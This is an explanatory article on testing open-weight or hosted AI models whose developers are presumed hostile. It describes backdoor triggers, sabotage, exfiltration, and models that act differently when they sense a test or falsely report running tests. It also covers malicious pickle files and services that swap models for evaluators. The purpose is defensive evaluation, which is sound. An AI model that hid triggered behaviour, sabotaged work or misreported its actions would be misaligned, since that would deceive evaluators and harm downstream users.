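# Safely evaluating AI models whose developers are presumed hostile

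## What is tested, and how a test can harm the tester

Most safety testing of AI models assumes that the developer also wants to know about the model's faults. The evaluator, meaning the person or body that runs the test, looks for mistakes that the developer usually has little reason to hide. Some evaluators cannot assume this, so they test a model on the assumption that its developer may have built it to do harm and may have expected it to be tested. A distrusted developer is one that the evaluator presumes to be hostile for the purpose of the test, though it may be innocent.

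Suppose programmers at a laboratory that writes hospital software want to use an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, as a coding assistant. The model is good and free to license, but the laboratory's government has warned against the company that made it. Somebody has to download the model, open it, try it on realistic tasks and tell the director whether it is safe to use. Each step can go wrong in its own way, and a precaution that makes one step safe may not make the next any safer.

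### What is in the download

The laboratory receives a folder of files, the model package. Numbers take up nearly all of the package, but some of the smaller files are programs or can start one.

| Part | What it does | Data or code |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The billions of numbers that training produced, which determine what the model writes | Data, though some older file formats can also carry code that runs on opening |
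| Configuration | A short file with the model's dimensions and settings | Data, but it can point the loading software to a program file in the same folder |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a number | Usually data; some packages bring their own tokenizer program |
| Chat template | A small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads | Code, normally in a restricted language; it runs at every exchange |
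| Program code | Extra files for models that standard software cannot load by itself | Code, with all the permissions of the user who runs it |

Data does nothing until a program reads it, but a hostile program file in the package could read the laboratory's other files or open a network connection before the model has produced a single word. This would be ordinary malware, which people have studied for decades. The weights execute nothing, so a virus scanner has little to find in them, yet they determine how the model will behave, and nobody can tell what that behaviour will be by looking at billions of numbers. The chat template falls between code and weights, because even when it cannot affect the machine, it composes the text that the model reads and could insert words that the user never typed.

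### How text becomes action

A language model takes in a text and calculates how likely each possible next token is. A separate program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again until the answer is complete. The model's weights are used only for this calculation, so an answer that reads "delete the patient database" does not by itself delete anything.

The danger to the database comes from the software around the model, which programmers often call a harness. The harness gives the model a text that lists the available tools and the format for requesting them. The model writes a request in that format, for example to run a command or fetch a web page. The harness detects the request, carries it out with whatever passwords and permissions the laboratory has given it, and adds the result to the model's input for the next round. A model running in this kind of loop is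 called an AI agent.

The damage a hostile model can do depends heavily on what its harness is allowed to do. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the RIKEN research centre in Kobe, concludes that the model and harness should be analysed together as one system. Matsuoka notes that a model running on a local machine with no network connection cannot contact its developer, whatever its weights encode. Even an uncompromised model can cause serious harm if its harness has too many permissions, because it may follow malicious instructions in an email or on a web page.

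Even with every tool switched off, a model can cause harm through the code it writes, because a programmer may copy that code from the test into a product. The programmer would then put the model's output into use, as the harness does when tools are on.

### Backdoors, triggers, exfiltration and sabotage

A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately built into a model and that stays hidden until a trigger appears. The hospital laboratory's assistant might write secure login pages for every client except one, whose page accepts a password that the client never set. The trigger here is that client's name in the request.

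Exfiltration means sending data out of an environment without permission. The assistant would be exfiltrating data if, while fixing a bug, it sent the database password to an outside server. Sabotage means deliberately doing a task badly or harmfully while appearing to do it properly. The assistant would be sabotaging a review of a colleague's code if it noticed a security hole and reported the code as clean. A backdoor can lead to exfiltration or sabotage, but both can happen without one. A model without a backdoor could sabotage every task it gets, though it would be easier to catch.

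Matsuoka writes the idea of a backdoor as a rule with two branches. In a shortened notation it reads:

$$
P_\theta(a \mid s)=
\begin{cases}
P_{\text{malicious}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s)=1\\
P_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s)=0
\end{cases}
$$

The left side is the probability that a system with weights θ produces the output or action *a* in the situation *s*. The situation includes the current conversation, the environment (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), the stored memory and the harness state. *T* equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. An attacker wants the malicious branch to work reliably when *T* is 1, the model to stay useful when *T* is 0, and as few accidental activations as possible. An evaluator who asks only ordinary questions will therefore see only the benign branch.

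*T* depends on much more than the words in the conversation. Matsuoka's list of possible triggers includes rare words, fixed phrases, combinations of two or three technical terms, dates, signs that the model is in real use, and the user's language, country or organisation. A trigger can also lie in a web page that a tool returns, in the model's permissions, or in something that builds up over several turns of a conversation. Testing every possibility is infeasible. If a trigger is a pair of terms from a stock of 10,000, there are about 50 million pairs, and a million short tests with one new pair each would cover 2 percent of them. Longer prompts cover more pairs at once, but adding a third term or a date to the trigger multiplies the number of combinations. An evaluator who tests the model only in a chat window barely varies the environment, memory or harness, so the results do not show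 how the same model would behave in a different harness.

### Accident, poisoning or intent

If the laboratory catches the assistant writing a login page that lets strangers in, the flaw may be accidental. Public code is full of bad login pages, and a model that learned from it will reproduce some of them. A third party may also have poisoned the model, either by planting bad examples where the developer was likely to collect training data or by altering the model after its release. Matsuoka names many people who could do this: those who fine-tune a model (train it further), merge it with another, compress it or maintain the packages around it, and anyone who breaks into the service that distributes it. Or the developer may have introduced the flaw deliberately. The developer has the most opportunity, since it controls the training, the intermediate versions, its own tests and the record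 of where everything came from.

The distinction hardly matters during the test, because a leaked password does the same harm whoever arranged the leak, but it matters a great deal for what the laboratory does next. If the fault was accidental, the laboratory can report it and wait for a fix. If a third party altered the copy, a fresh copy from the original source may be sound, whereas poisoned training data would affect the original too. If the developer intended the behaviour, the laboratory has no reason to trust another version from the same developer.

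Behaviour alone rarely shows which of these happened. A page that fails for a single client looks deliberate, but models also pick up odd associations from their training data. Matsuoka adds explanations that don't involve the weights: instructions planted in the agent's memory, a malicious plugin, a text that hijacked a clean model during one session, malware in the package, or a company that keeps whatever users type into its hosted service. All of these can cause the same loss of data, but each requires different evidence and a different remedy.

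### Three routes to harm

Opening the package can harm the laboratory if code in the package runs on the machine used to open it. This can happen even if the model never produces any text, and regardless of how the model would have behaved.

While running, the model can harm the laboratory if the harness gives it access to something valuable. The laboratory has a reason to allow some access, because it wants to know how the model handles real programming work, which involves running commands, installing software and reading other people's files.

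The harm can also come months later, without any damage to the evaluator's machines. A dangerous model does well on every test, the evaluator wrongly reports that it is safe, and the hospitals install it with real passwords and patient records. The people harmed may never have heard of the test. An evaluator who mistakes an ordinary bug for a backdoor makes the opposite error, falsely accusing a company and perhaps throwing away a useful model.

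| What goes wrong | Safeguards that answer it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the package runs on the machine that opens it | Inspecting the files before loading them; formats that hold only numbers; opening the package on a machine with nothing of value on it | How the model behaves, which no scan of the files reveals |
| The running model does harm through its tools | A sandbox (an isolated environment for the model's actions); no network, or an allow-list of permitted destinations; dummy passwords and data; a monitor, human or program, that can stop the run | Anything the model holds back until after the test |
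| The evaluator wrongly calls the model safe | Searching for triggers; examining the weights; testing in the harness that people will actually use; claiming no more than the tests support | Any trigger that nobody tried |

An evaluator who contains a model most strictly may learn the least about how it would behave in use. The surest protection against exfiltration over a network is an air gap, which means that the test machine has no network connection to the outside world. But then no live web page reaches the model, so a trigger that arrives in one never fires. A bare machine with dummy data also looks little like a hospital's, and some models have evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that somebody is testing them. Recorded web pages and realistic false records can make the test more lifelike, but they take work to prepare and contain only what the evaluator thought to include.

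### Who presumes hostility, and of whom

Evaluators seldom presume hostility because of evidence about a particular set of weights. The presumption often comes from a government, and governments apply it to different firms for different reasons. US law describes the fear in terms close to those above. Mayer Brown's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), written for government contractors, describes a procurement statute that defines supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Two US decisions in 2026 show how widely the applications can differ.

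The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and to remove the ones they had. The order is dated July 24, but DHS filed the notice for public inspection only on October 19, and it appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, the next day, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026). DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, on the recommendation of a federal council that the Act created. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), which also reports that South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service on government computers in February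 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes DHS's reasons for the order. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives intelligence services wide access to company infrastructure. The hosted service collects personal information through user accounts, users may send sensitive data to China in their prompts, and outside researchers found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app. DHS also wrote, "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

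Nearly all of this concerns the hosted service and the app. A laboratory that runs downloaded weights on its own disconnected machine sends DeepSeek no prompts and opens no account, so the sentence about the models themselves is the most relevant to it. The order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which seems to include another company's product with DeepSeek weights inside. Until removal is complete, DHS encourages agencies to monitor network traffic, log more and control exfiltration, all of which guard against harm from a running system. EconoTimes notes that DHS does not allege that anyone breached federal data. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, objected to "overstretching the concept of national security".

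The other decision was against an American firm, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its Pentagon contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that the formal letters, dated March 3, invoked both the procurement law that contains the definition above and the 2018 Act that DHS later used against DeepSeek. Croxton (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

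Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with different results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation under the procurement law as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also found that Anthropic's products were no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for seeing a national security risk in Claude's continued use (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026), and rejected the claim of retaliation.

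Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of a military operation. The majority did not have a hidden trigger in mind. Anthropic's restrictions were in its contract, where the Pentagon could read them, and the company maintains that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. An evaluator who shared the Pentagon's worry would give the model military tasks and record when it refuses or stops, rather than search for backdoors.

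On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic objected that the ruling gives the Pentagon power over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". On November 20 Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

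Matsuoka refuses to count a developer's country, legal home or brand as evidence of a backdoor, and wants evaluators to judge each copy of a model by its history and behaviour. This need not conflict with a government's caution, because a laboratory can presume hostility when deciding how carefully to open the package without presuming it in the report. Matsuoka offers a scale of evidence for the report. Without an observation that others could reproduce, a claim that some capability or motive exists is only a hypothesis. As worded, both the DHS sentence about malware and the appeals court's worry about shutdowns describe things that might happen. A backdoor that researchers built into a model themselves proves that such a backdoor can work, but not that any company's product has one. Suspicious behaviour in an official, unaltered release is stronger evidence, but does not establish intent.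 The hospital laboratory, with its login page that fails for one client, would have evidence of this kind, which would give it good reason to reject the model but would not yet show whom to blame.

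## How malware laboratories handle hostile programs

Security analysts have been taking apart programs written by presumed enemies for decades, so an evaluator with a distrusted model can reuse some of their precautions. Suppose a hospital clerk receives an email with an unfamiliar program attached and passes it to a malware laboratory. The analyst there wants to learn what the program does and whom it contacts, without letting it harm the laboratory's computers.

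### Fingerprinting and reading the file

The analyst starts by computing a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's entire contents. Monnappa (2018), in *Learning Malware Analysis*, points out that file names don't identify malware, because the same program can appear under many names while its hash stays the same. The hash guards against mix-ups, and searching for it in shared databases can show that someone has already analysed the program. In sensitive cases, Anson, in *Malware Analysis*, advises looking up the hash instead of uploading the file, since an upload may expose confidential data. A search that finds nothing proves little because, as Monnappa notes, malware authors often alter tiny details of a program, which changes the hash completely.

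The analyst next examines the program without running it, so it has no chance to steal anything. This is called static analysis, and *Practical Malware Analysis* (Sikorski and Honig, 2012), a standard textbook, describes it as the usual first step. The file contains machine code, a series of numbers that the processor carries out as instructions. A tool called a disassembler translates these into named operations that the analyst can read, such as "compare" and "jump". In the clerk's attachment, the analyst might find a server's address and instructions that compare today's date with June 1 and jump to the password-stealing part if that date has passed.

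Many malware authors compress or encrypt their code so that the readable version exists only in the computer's memory after the program has started. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021) reports that such tricks forced analysts to rely on a more resource-intensive method.

### Running it on a disposable machine

The more demanding method is dynamic analysis, in which the analyst runs the program and watches what it does. This usually happens in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs its own operating system inside a real one. NIST, the US standards institute, gives guidance on this in *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013). Ideally, the analyst runs the malware in a virtual machine on an isolated test system and watches from the host, the real computer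 underneath, which stays uninfected. Afterwards the analyst replaces the infected virtual machine with a known good copy.

Watching from outside matters because malware can tamper with the tools on the machine it infects. Souppaya and Scarfone also want analysts to examine an infected disk with a separate, trusted toolkit, since the machine's own antivirus software may no longer report what it finds.

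The good copy is typically a snapshot, a saved image of the virtual machine's complete state. Monnappa's procedure is to restore the clean snapshot, start the monitoring tools, run the malware, and then stop the tools. Skipping the first step would spoil the evidence even if nothing escaped. Packt's *Maintenance and snapshotting* warns that an analyst who runs one piece of malware on top of another can no longer tell which left which traces, or which traces came from normal activity. Cucci (2024), in *Evasive Malware*, also recommends taking snapshots at key points during a run, so that the analyst can return to the last one if a tool crashes or loses control of the malware.

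Software can do much of this automatically. CAPE, an open-source malware sandbox, starts a fresh virtual machine for every analysis. It records the requests the program makes to the operating system, the files it creates, changes or deletes, and its network traffic. It also takes screenshots and copies the machine's memory. That copy can contain a readable version of code that was compressed in the original file, so analysts tend to alternate between static and dynamic analysis. In the steps listed by SANS, a security training organisation, the analyst repeats both until the questions are answered, then saves the findings and cleans the laboratory.

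Malware can escape from a virtual machine to its host. Kendall and McMillan (2007) warned that a worm exploiting an unknown vulnerability in a service on the host would get out even if the two machines shared only a private network. Cucci considers an escape unlikely but still runs a different operating system on the host, so that escaped Windows malware would probably be unable to infect it. Convenience features such as a shared clipboard are a more ordinary danger, because malware may be able to read a password that the analyst has just copied. Cucci also reports learning "the hard way" that malware can reach everything in a shared folder.

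It is hard to know how carefully researchers follow such advice. *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (Rossow, 2012) reported that 71 percent of the papers in a survey of malware research described no security precautions, though some of those researchers may have taken precautions without reporting them.

### A simulated internet

Much malware does little without a network, because it has to fetch instructions or further parts of itself. With a real connection, though, it may attack other people's computers. *Practical Containment for Measuring Modern Malware Systems* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) explains that containment has to protect others while letting the malware behave as it normally would. It also reports that researchers often treated containment superficially or ignored it. Analysis software lets the analyst choose a compromise for each run. The options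 below come from Cucci's advice and from *Per-Analysis Network Routing*, part of the documentation for Cuckoo, the sandbox from which CAPE is derived.

| Network setting | What the malware can reach | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside its own machine | It may not run fully, or at all |
| Private network with simulated services | Imitations of internet services on a neighbouring virtual machine | The imitations cannot supply what the real servers would have sent |
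| Live internet | Everything, including its author's servers | It can steal data from the machine or use it to commit crimes |

Cucci nearly always uses the private network. A second virtual machine on it simulates the internet, using software such as INetSim, which Sikorski and Honig call the best free tool for the purpose. When the clerk's attachment looks up its server's address, the simulator can reply with its own address. The program then connects to the simulator and sends whatever it has collected, and the analyst reads in the log what would have left the hospital. If the program tries to download another component, it gets only a harmless substitute. The missing component may be the part that does the damage, so in special cases Cucci accepts the risk of a live connection.

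INetSim can also give a false date. In its "faketime" mode, the analyst can shift the date and time reported by all the services that use them, according to Help Net Security's *Analyze the network behavior of unknown malware samples*. An analyst who has seen the code compare the date with June 1 can set INetSim's date to June 2 and watch what the program does. This works only if the program takes the date from the network.

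### Malware that stays quiet

Some malware first checks whether it is running on an analysis machine and does nothing harmful if it is. Maffia and colleagues measured how common this is by running 183,340 Windows programs with a tool that could recognise and defeat 53 evasion techniques, so that the programs kept running. More than 40 percent of the malware from 2020 used at least one technique, up from about 30 percent in 2016. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) cites measurements ranging from 40 to 80 percent.

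Laboratories respond by making the machine look more like one that somebody uses. Cucci gives it plenty of memory and disk space, because a small amount of either suggests a virtual machine. *MLRan* (2025), a study of ransomware, recommends simulating a user who opens files and browses the web. Malware authors then look for other signs of a laboratory. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) counts three completed rounds of this contest and proposes a fourth.

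Analysts can also run the same program in several environments and compare what it does. Maffia and colleagues describe this as a common way to find "split personality" malware, which behaves differently when it detects signs of analysis. One environment can be a physical computer with no virtual machine, though this is slower and harder to monitor.

They found that harmless programs also used four of the supposed evasion techniques for ordinary reasons, so a check on the environment does not prove bad intent. They also found that malware had become less likely to look for virtual machines, probably because companies now run many of their real servers on them. Malware that avoided every virtual machine would miss many of its victims.

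### What carries over to a model

Of the malware analyst's practices, distrust is the easiest to apply to AI models. An analyst isolates a program without waiting for proof that it is hostile, and the hospital laboratory can treat its downloaded coding assistant the same way. Even the analyst's methods work on the program files in the model package, because those files are ordinary code that can be read and run in a sandbox.

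Disposable machines work well for testing AI agents. An agent installs software, edits files and may leave itself notes for later sessions. Restoring a clean snapshot removes all of this, as long as the evaluator also clears any memory that the harness keeps elsewhere. The weights do not change while the model runs, so every test can begin with the same model. The evaluator can also save the conversation and the machine halfway through a task, then resume from that point many times. Simulated services are useful in AI tests too, but an agent that reads web pages needs more convincing ones than most malware does.

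A hash is less useful to the evaluator than to the malware analyst. If it matches the one the developer published, no third party has altered the file since publication. But when the developer is the suspect, a match doesn't show that the file is safe.

### Weights cannot be read like code

A disassembler works because the processor's manual defines what each instruction does. In the clerk's attachment, the comparison with June 1 is at a specific place in the code, and an analyst who finds it learns the trigger without having to guess it. Static analysis of this kind does not work on a model's weights, because no manual defines what each weight does.

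A model with the same trigger would contain no such comparison. The software that runs the model does much the same arithmetic with the weights whatever the input. A date in the prompt only changes the numbers in these calculations, and with them the most likely next token. Matsuoka's two-branch rule describes how such a model behaves, but nobody can open the file and find the two branches. Researchers can examine weights for signs of a backdoor, but their methods rely on measurement and statistics and do not produce a listing of what the model will do.

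Without static analysis, dynamic analysis is weaker too. A malware analyst can see which parts of the code ran during a test and read the parts that did not. *MLRan* cites a 2021 finding by Küchler and colleagues that 98 percent of the code blocks that ran at all did so within the first two minutes, which gives laboratories a reason to stop a test then. Model evaluators have no comparable measure. A typical answer uses most of the weights, so evaluators can't find what a test missed by looking for unused ones.

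### One run is not enough

Most of the clerk's attachment will behave the same way each time if the analyst restores the same snapshot and the same date. A model often will not, because the program that picks each token usually does so partly at random. An assistant might write a safe login page on Monday and an unsafe one on Tuesday in reply to the same request. If it misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* runs is

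$$
1-(1-p)^n
$$

If the behaviour has a 1 percent chance of appearing in each run, 100 runs would have about a 63 percent chance of catching it, and the evaluator would need 299 runs for a 95 percent chance. The evaluator could remove most of the variation between runs by always choosing the most likely token, but then a reply that normally appears once in a hundred runs might never appear.

All of those runs cover a single request, and there are far too many possible triggers to try them all. The evaluator can't narrow them down by reading instructions in the code, as a malware analyst can. The evaluator can easily supply a false date, for example, but has to guess which date to try.

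Comparing environments still works if the evaluator allows for chance. The hospital laboratory could give the assistant the same task on a bare test machine and on one that looks like a hospital's. One bad result on the second machine would mean little, but 30 in 100 runs, compared with none in 100 on the first, would be hard to explain as luck. Making the second machine convincing may be harder than it is for malware, because a model with evaluation awareness can pick up clues from the wording of the task as well as from the computer. The decline in checks for virtual machines offers some hope, because many companies run coding agents in sandboxes for ordinary work, and a backdoor that stayed inactive in every sandbox would also miss some of its targets.

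### A specimen that talks to the analyst

Malware can display a false error message, but it can't discuss the analysis. A model can explain a suspicious line of code or claim to have run tests it never ran. It can also ask for a password or internet access, saying the task requires it. A tired programmer who has worked with a helpful assistant all week might agree. If the evaluator uses a second AI model to read the logs, the model being evaluated can address that model too.

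NIST's rule about infected machines is a good defence against part of this. The evaluator should record commands, file changes and network requests from outside the sandbox and check the model's account against them. If the model reports that all tests passed but the log shows that it never started them, the report is false. The log is much less useful when the model reviews a colleague's code and reports no security holes. It will show that the model opened the right files, but somebody who understands the code still has to read them to find out whether the report is true.

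## Obtaining the model and opening its files

Before testing its coding assistant, the hospital laboratory has to decide how to access the model. It can download the weights and run them itself, or send questions to the developer's hosted service and read the answers. Using the service takes far less work, but it lets a distrusted developer control the model during the test.

### A copy or a connection

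A developer that hosts the model itself sees every test question and the account it came from. If it recognises the evaluator, it can answer with a harmless model and give its other customers a different one. The developer then doesn't need to put a backdoor in the weights, because it switches models on its own servers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that spots well-known test questions and uses the advertised model only for those. The paper is concerned with companies that want to save on computing, but a hostile developer could do the same.

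An evaluator that tests a model through the developer's service also reveals its questions to the developer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tests models partly on private benchmarks. When it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it ran the weights itself on cloud-based processors. An evaluator that runs the weights itself may set the model up badly and then blame the model for poor results. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing a score that DeepSeek had reported on a science test.

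A copy also stays the same, so an evaluator can repeat a test a year later. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that providers can't change or withdraw an open-weight model once somebody is running it privately. Evaluators can also examine a copy from the inside. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, rank evaluators' access from "black-box", where they see only inputs and outputs, to "white-box", where they have access to everything. Some methods of looking for backdoors in the weights need more than black-box access.

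Sometimes a model's weights are not yet available to download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. They ran only a selection of their tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and their overall estimate of its hacking ability was less certain than their estimates for other models because it rested on a single benchmark. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the British institute's plan to test Kimi K3 once its weights were public.

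The laboratory learns little about the hosted service by testing a copy, because the service may run different weights or add hidden instructions. If the hospitals will use the service, someone has to test it too. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, accepts that running a Chinese model on American hardware stops data from flowing to China, but calls this "not enough", partly because the model repeats Chinese government positions wherever it runs. The copy also comes as a folder of files, and opening them carries a risk that users of the service don't face.

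### Checking which model a service runs

Researchers have developed several ways to check whether a service runs the model it advertises. Most of this work is about dishonest resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and 187 research papers that had used them. They tested eight models on each of three of the services, using a method that identifies a model from its answers to specially chosen questions. Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed the test and three more differed substantially from the official versions. On a medical exam, one Google model scored about 84 percent through Google's own service and about 37 percent through the resellers. The researchers caution that a match with some other model supports the suspicion of a swap but does not prove it. An evaluator who has to buy access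 through a reseller may test the wrong company's model.

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues defeated this check by giving three models a one-sentence hidden instruction to use a false name. A better check compares two sets of answers to the same questions, one from the service and one from a trusted copy of the model. The evaluator measures how much the sets differ, then shuffles the answers between them many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the service is probably running something else.

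This works less well when the provider swaps models only some of the time. Cai and colleagues write the answers that the evaluator then receives as a mixture:

$$
P_{\text{mixed}}(y \mid x)=p\,P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x)+(1-p)\,P_{\text{alt}}(y \mid x)
$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the answer, and *p* is the share of requests that go to the advertised model, with the rest going to the substitute. When a compressed version of the same model supplied a fifth of the answers, the test did no better than chance. A very different substitute would be easier to notice, but a hostile developer could also swap models in far fewer than a fifth of conversations.

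Some services report the probability the model assigned to each token, which gives much stronger evidence than text alone. The evaluator still needs a trusted copy to compare with, and the provider can stop reporting these probabilities. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), outside auditors typically see only what an ordinary user sees. With text alone, large changes are easier to catch than small ones. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reliably detected hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules, but missed mildly compressed versions of two of the three models tested.

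These checks can also wrongly flag honest companies. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried six existing methods on a coding service that was running the advertised model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine legitimate configurations. Every method raised false alarms in at least one configuration, and three rejected the service every time the model's step-by-step reasoning was switched off. Lu and colleagues' own method rejects a service only if none of the permitted configurations explains the evidence. It wrongly rejected the honest service in 1.4 percent of audits when they compared their measurements with all nine configurations, down from 68.6 percent when they used only the default one.

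None of this helps much if the developer is the suspect and keeps its weights secret. For such models, Lu and colleagues take their reference answers from the developer's own service. Those answers can help expose a reseller, but they can't show that the developer treats evaluators and hospitals alike. The laboratory could send the same questions from an official account and from one that looks like a small clinic's, then compare the answers. This might reveal that the developer favours certain accounts, but not that it recognises certain questions.

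Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware, meaning processors that can certify which software and weights they are running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using this hardware reduced the processor's output by less than 3 percent. The evaluator then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. But the developer has to agree to use the hardware and let outsiders verify the software and weights, which a hostile developer has little reason to do.

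### Why loading a file can run a program

If the laboratory downloads the model, the most urgent danger is the file format of the weights. Python, the programming language most AI researchers use, has a built-in format called pickle for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data. Some instructions supply a number or a piece of text. Others tell Python to find a named function and run it, which is useful for rebuilding complicated objects. But the file can name almost any function on the computer, including one that runs operating system commands.

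Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, demonstrates the problem on its help page *Pickle Scanning*. Loading the page's small example file prints a taunting message and then returns the expected data. A hostile file could copy passwords instead of printing a message, and the model would still load and work normally.

Pickle files remain common. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found them in 44.9 percent of the repositories (online folders) of Hugging Face models with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. The risk is lower for large language models than for most others, since the developers of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 published their weights in a safer format. However, some people who shared fine-tuned versions of those models added a pickle file containing their training settings.

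One defence is a scanner, which checks the file against a list of dangerous functions. Another is a restricted loader, which opens the file but allows only functions on a permitted list. Kellas and colleagues compared two scanners and two restricted loaders on 84 malicious files, some real and some made for testing, and 252 harmless ones.

| Tool | Type | Malicious files caught or blocked (of 84) | Harmless files wrongly flagged or refused (of 252) |
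|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner that reads the file | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Scanner that watches the file load | 44 | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Restricted loader | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 84 | 51 |

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which analyses the software library that produced a model, works out which functions a harmless model from that library would need, and permits only those. The loader in PyTorch, the most popular AI library, uses one fixed list of permitted functions for all models, so it rejects harmless files more often than PickleBall does. This loader has been PyTorch's default since November 2024, though some libraries switch it off to keep older models working.

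An evaluator with a distrusted model should prefer a restricted loader to a scanner, even if the loader refuses a third of harmless files. A wrongly refused file delays the laboratory by an afternoon, but a malicious file that a scanner misses could compromise the machine. A hostile developer can also test its file against the public scanners before release and change it until they detect nothing. Restricted loaders may have gaps too. Kellas and colleagues concede that somebody might combine permitted functions into an attack, though they knew of no case.

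### What safetensors removes

The safetensors format avoids the problem by leaving out the instructions. A safetensors file contains the model's numbers and a block of descriptive text, and the loader only has to copy the numbers into memory. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) compared eight ways of saving models and marked only safetensors as safe. Kellas and colleagues are less strict about some of the other formats, because nobody had seen real attacks that used them.

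Safetensors makes opening the weights much safer, but it doesn't affect what the model has learned or how other software handles the descriptive text and settings that come with the weights. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that three libraries published by Apple, Salesforce and NVIDIA could run code hidden in a model's settings. Two of the three worked only with safetensors files. All three have since fixed the flaw, and as of December 2025 Unit 42 had found no attacks that used it. But in October 2025 it counted more than a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face use, all of which also read files from untrusted sources.

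### Models that bring their own code

Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library, runs the program files in a model package only if the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found that many developers thought the setting only let the library read descriptive information.

They counted the models that come with such files on five hosting sites and checked what protection each site documented as of October 2025.

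| Site | Models | Models with their own code | Checks on uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) | Automatic scans for malware, unsafe pickle files and leaked passwords |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) | No automatic scans documented |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) | No automatic scans documented |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | No automatic scans documented |
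| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | Maintainers review each contribution |

Only a small percentage of models on the big sites have Python files in their packages, but some of the best-known models do. Siddiq and colleagues give DeepSeek-R1 as an example. None of the five sites fully isolates this code when a user loads a model.

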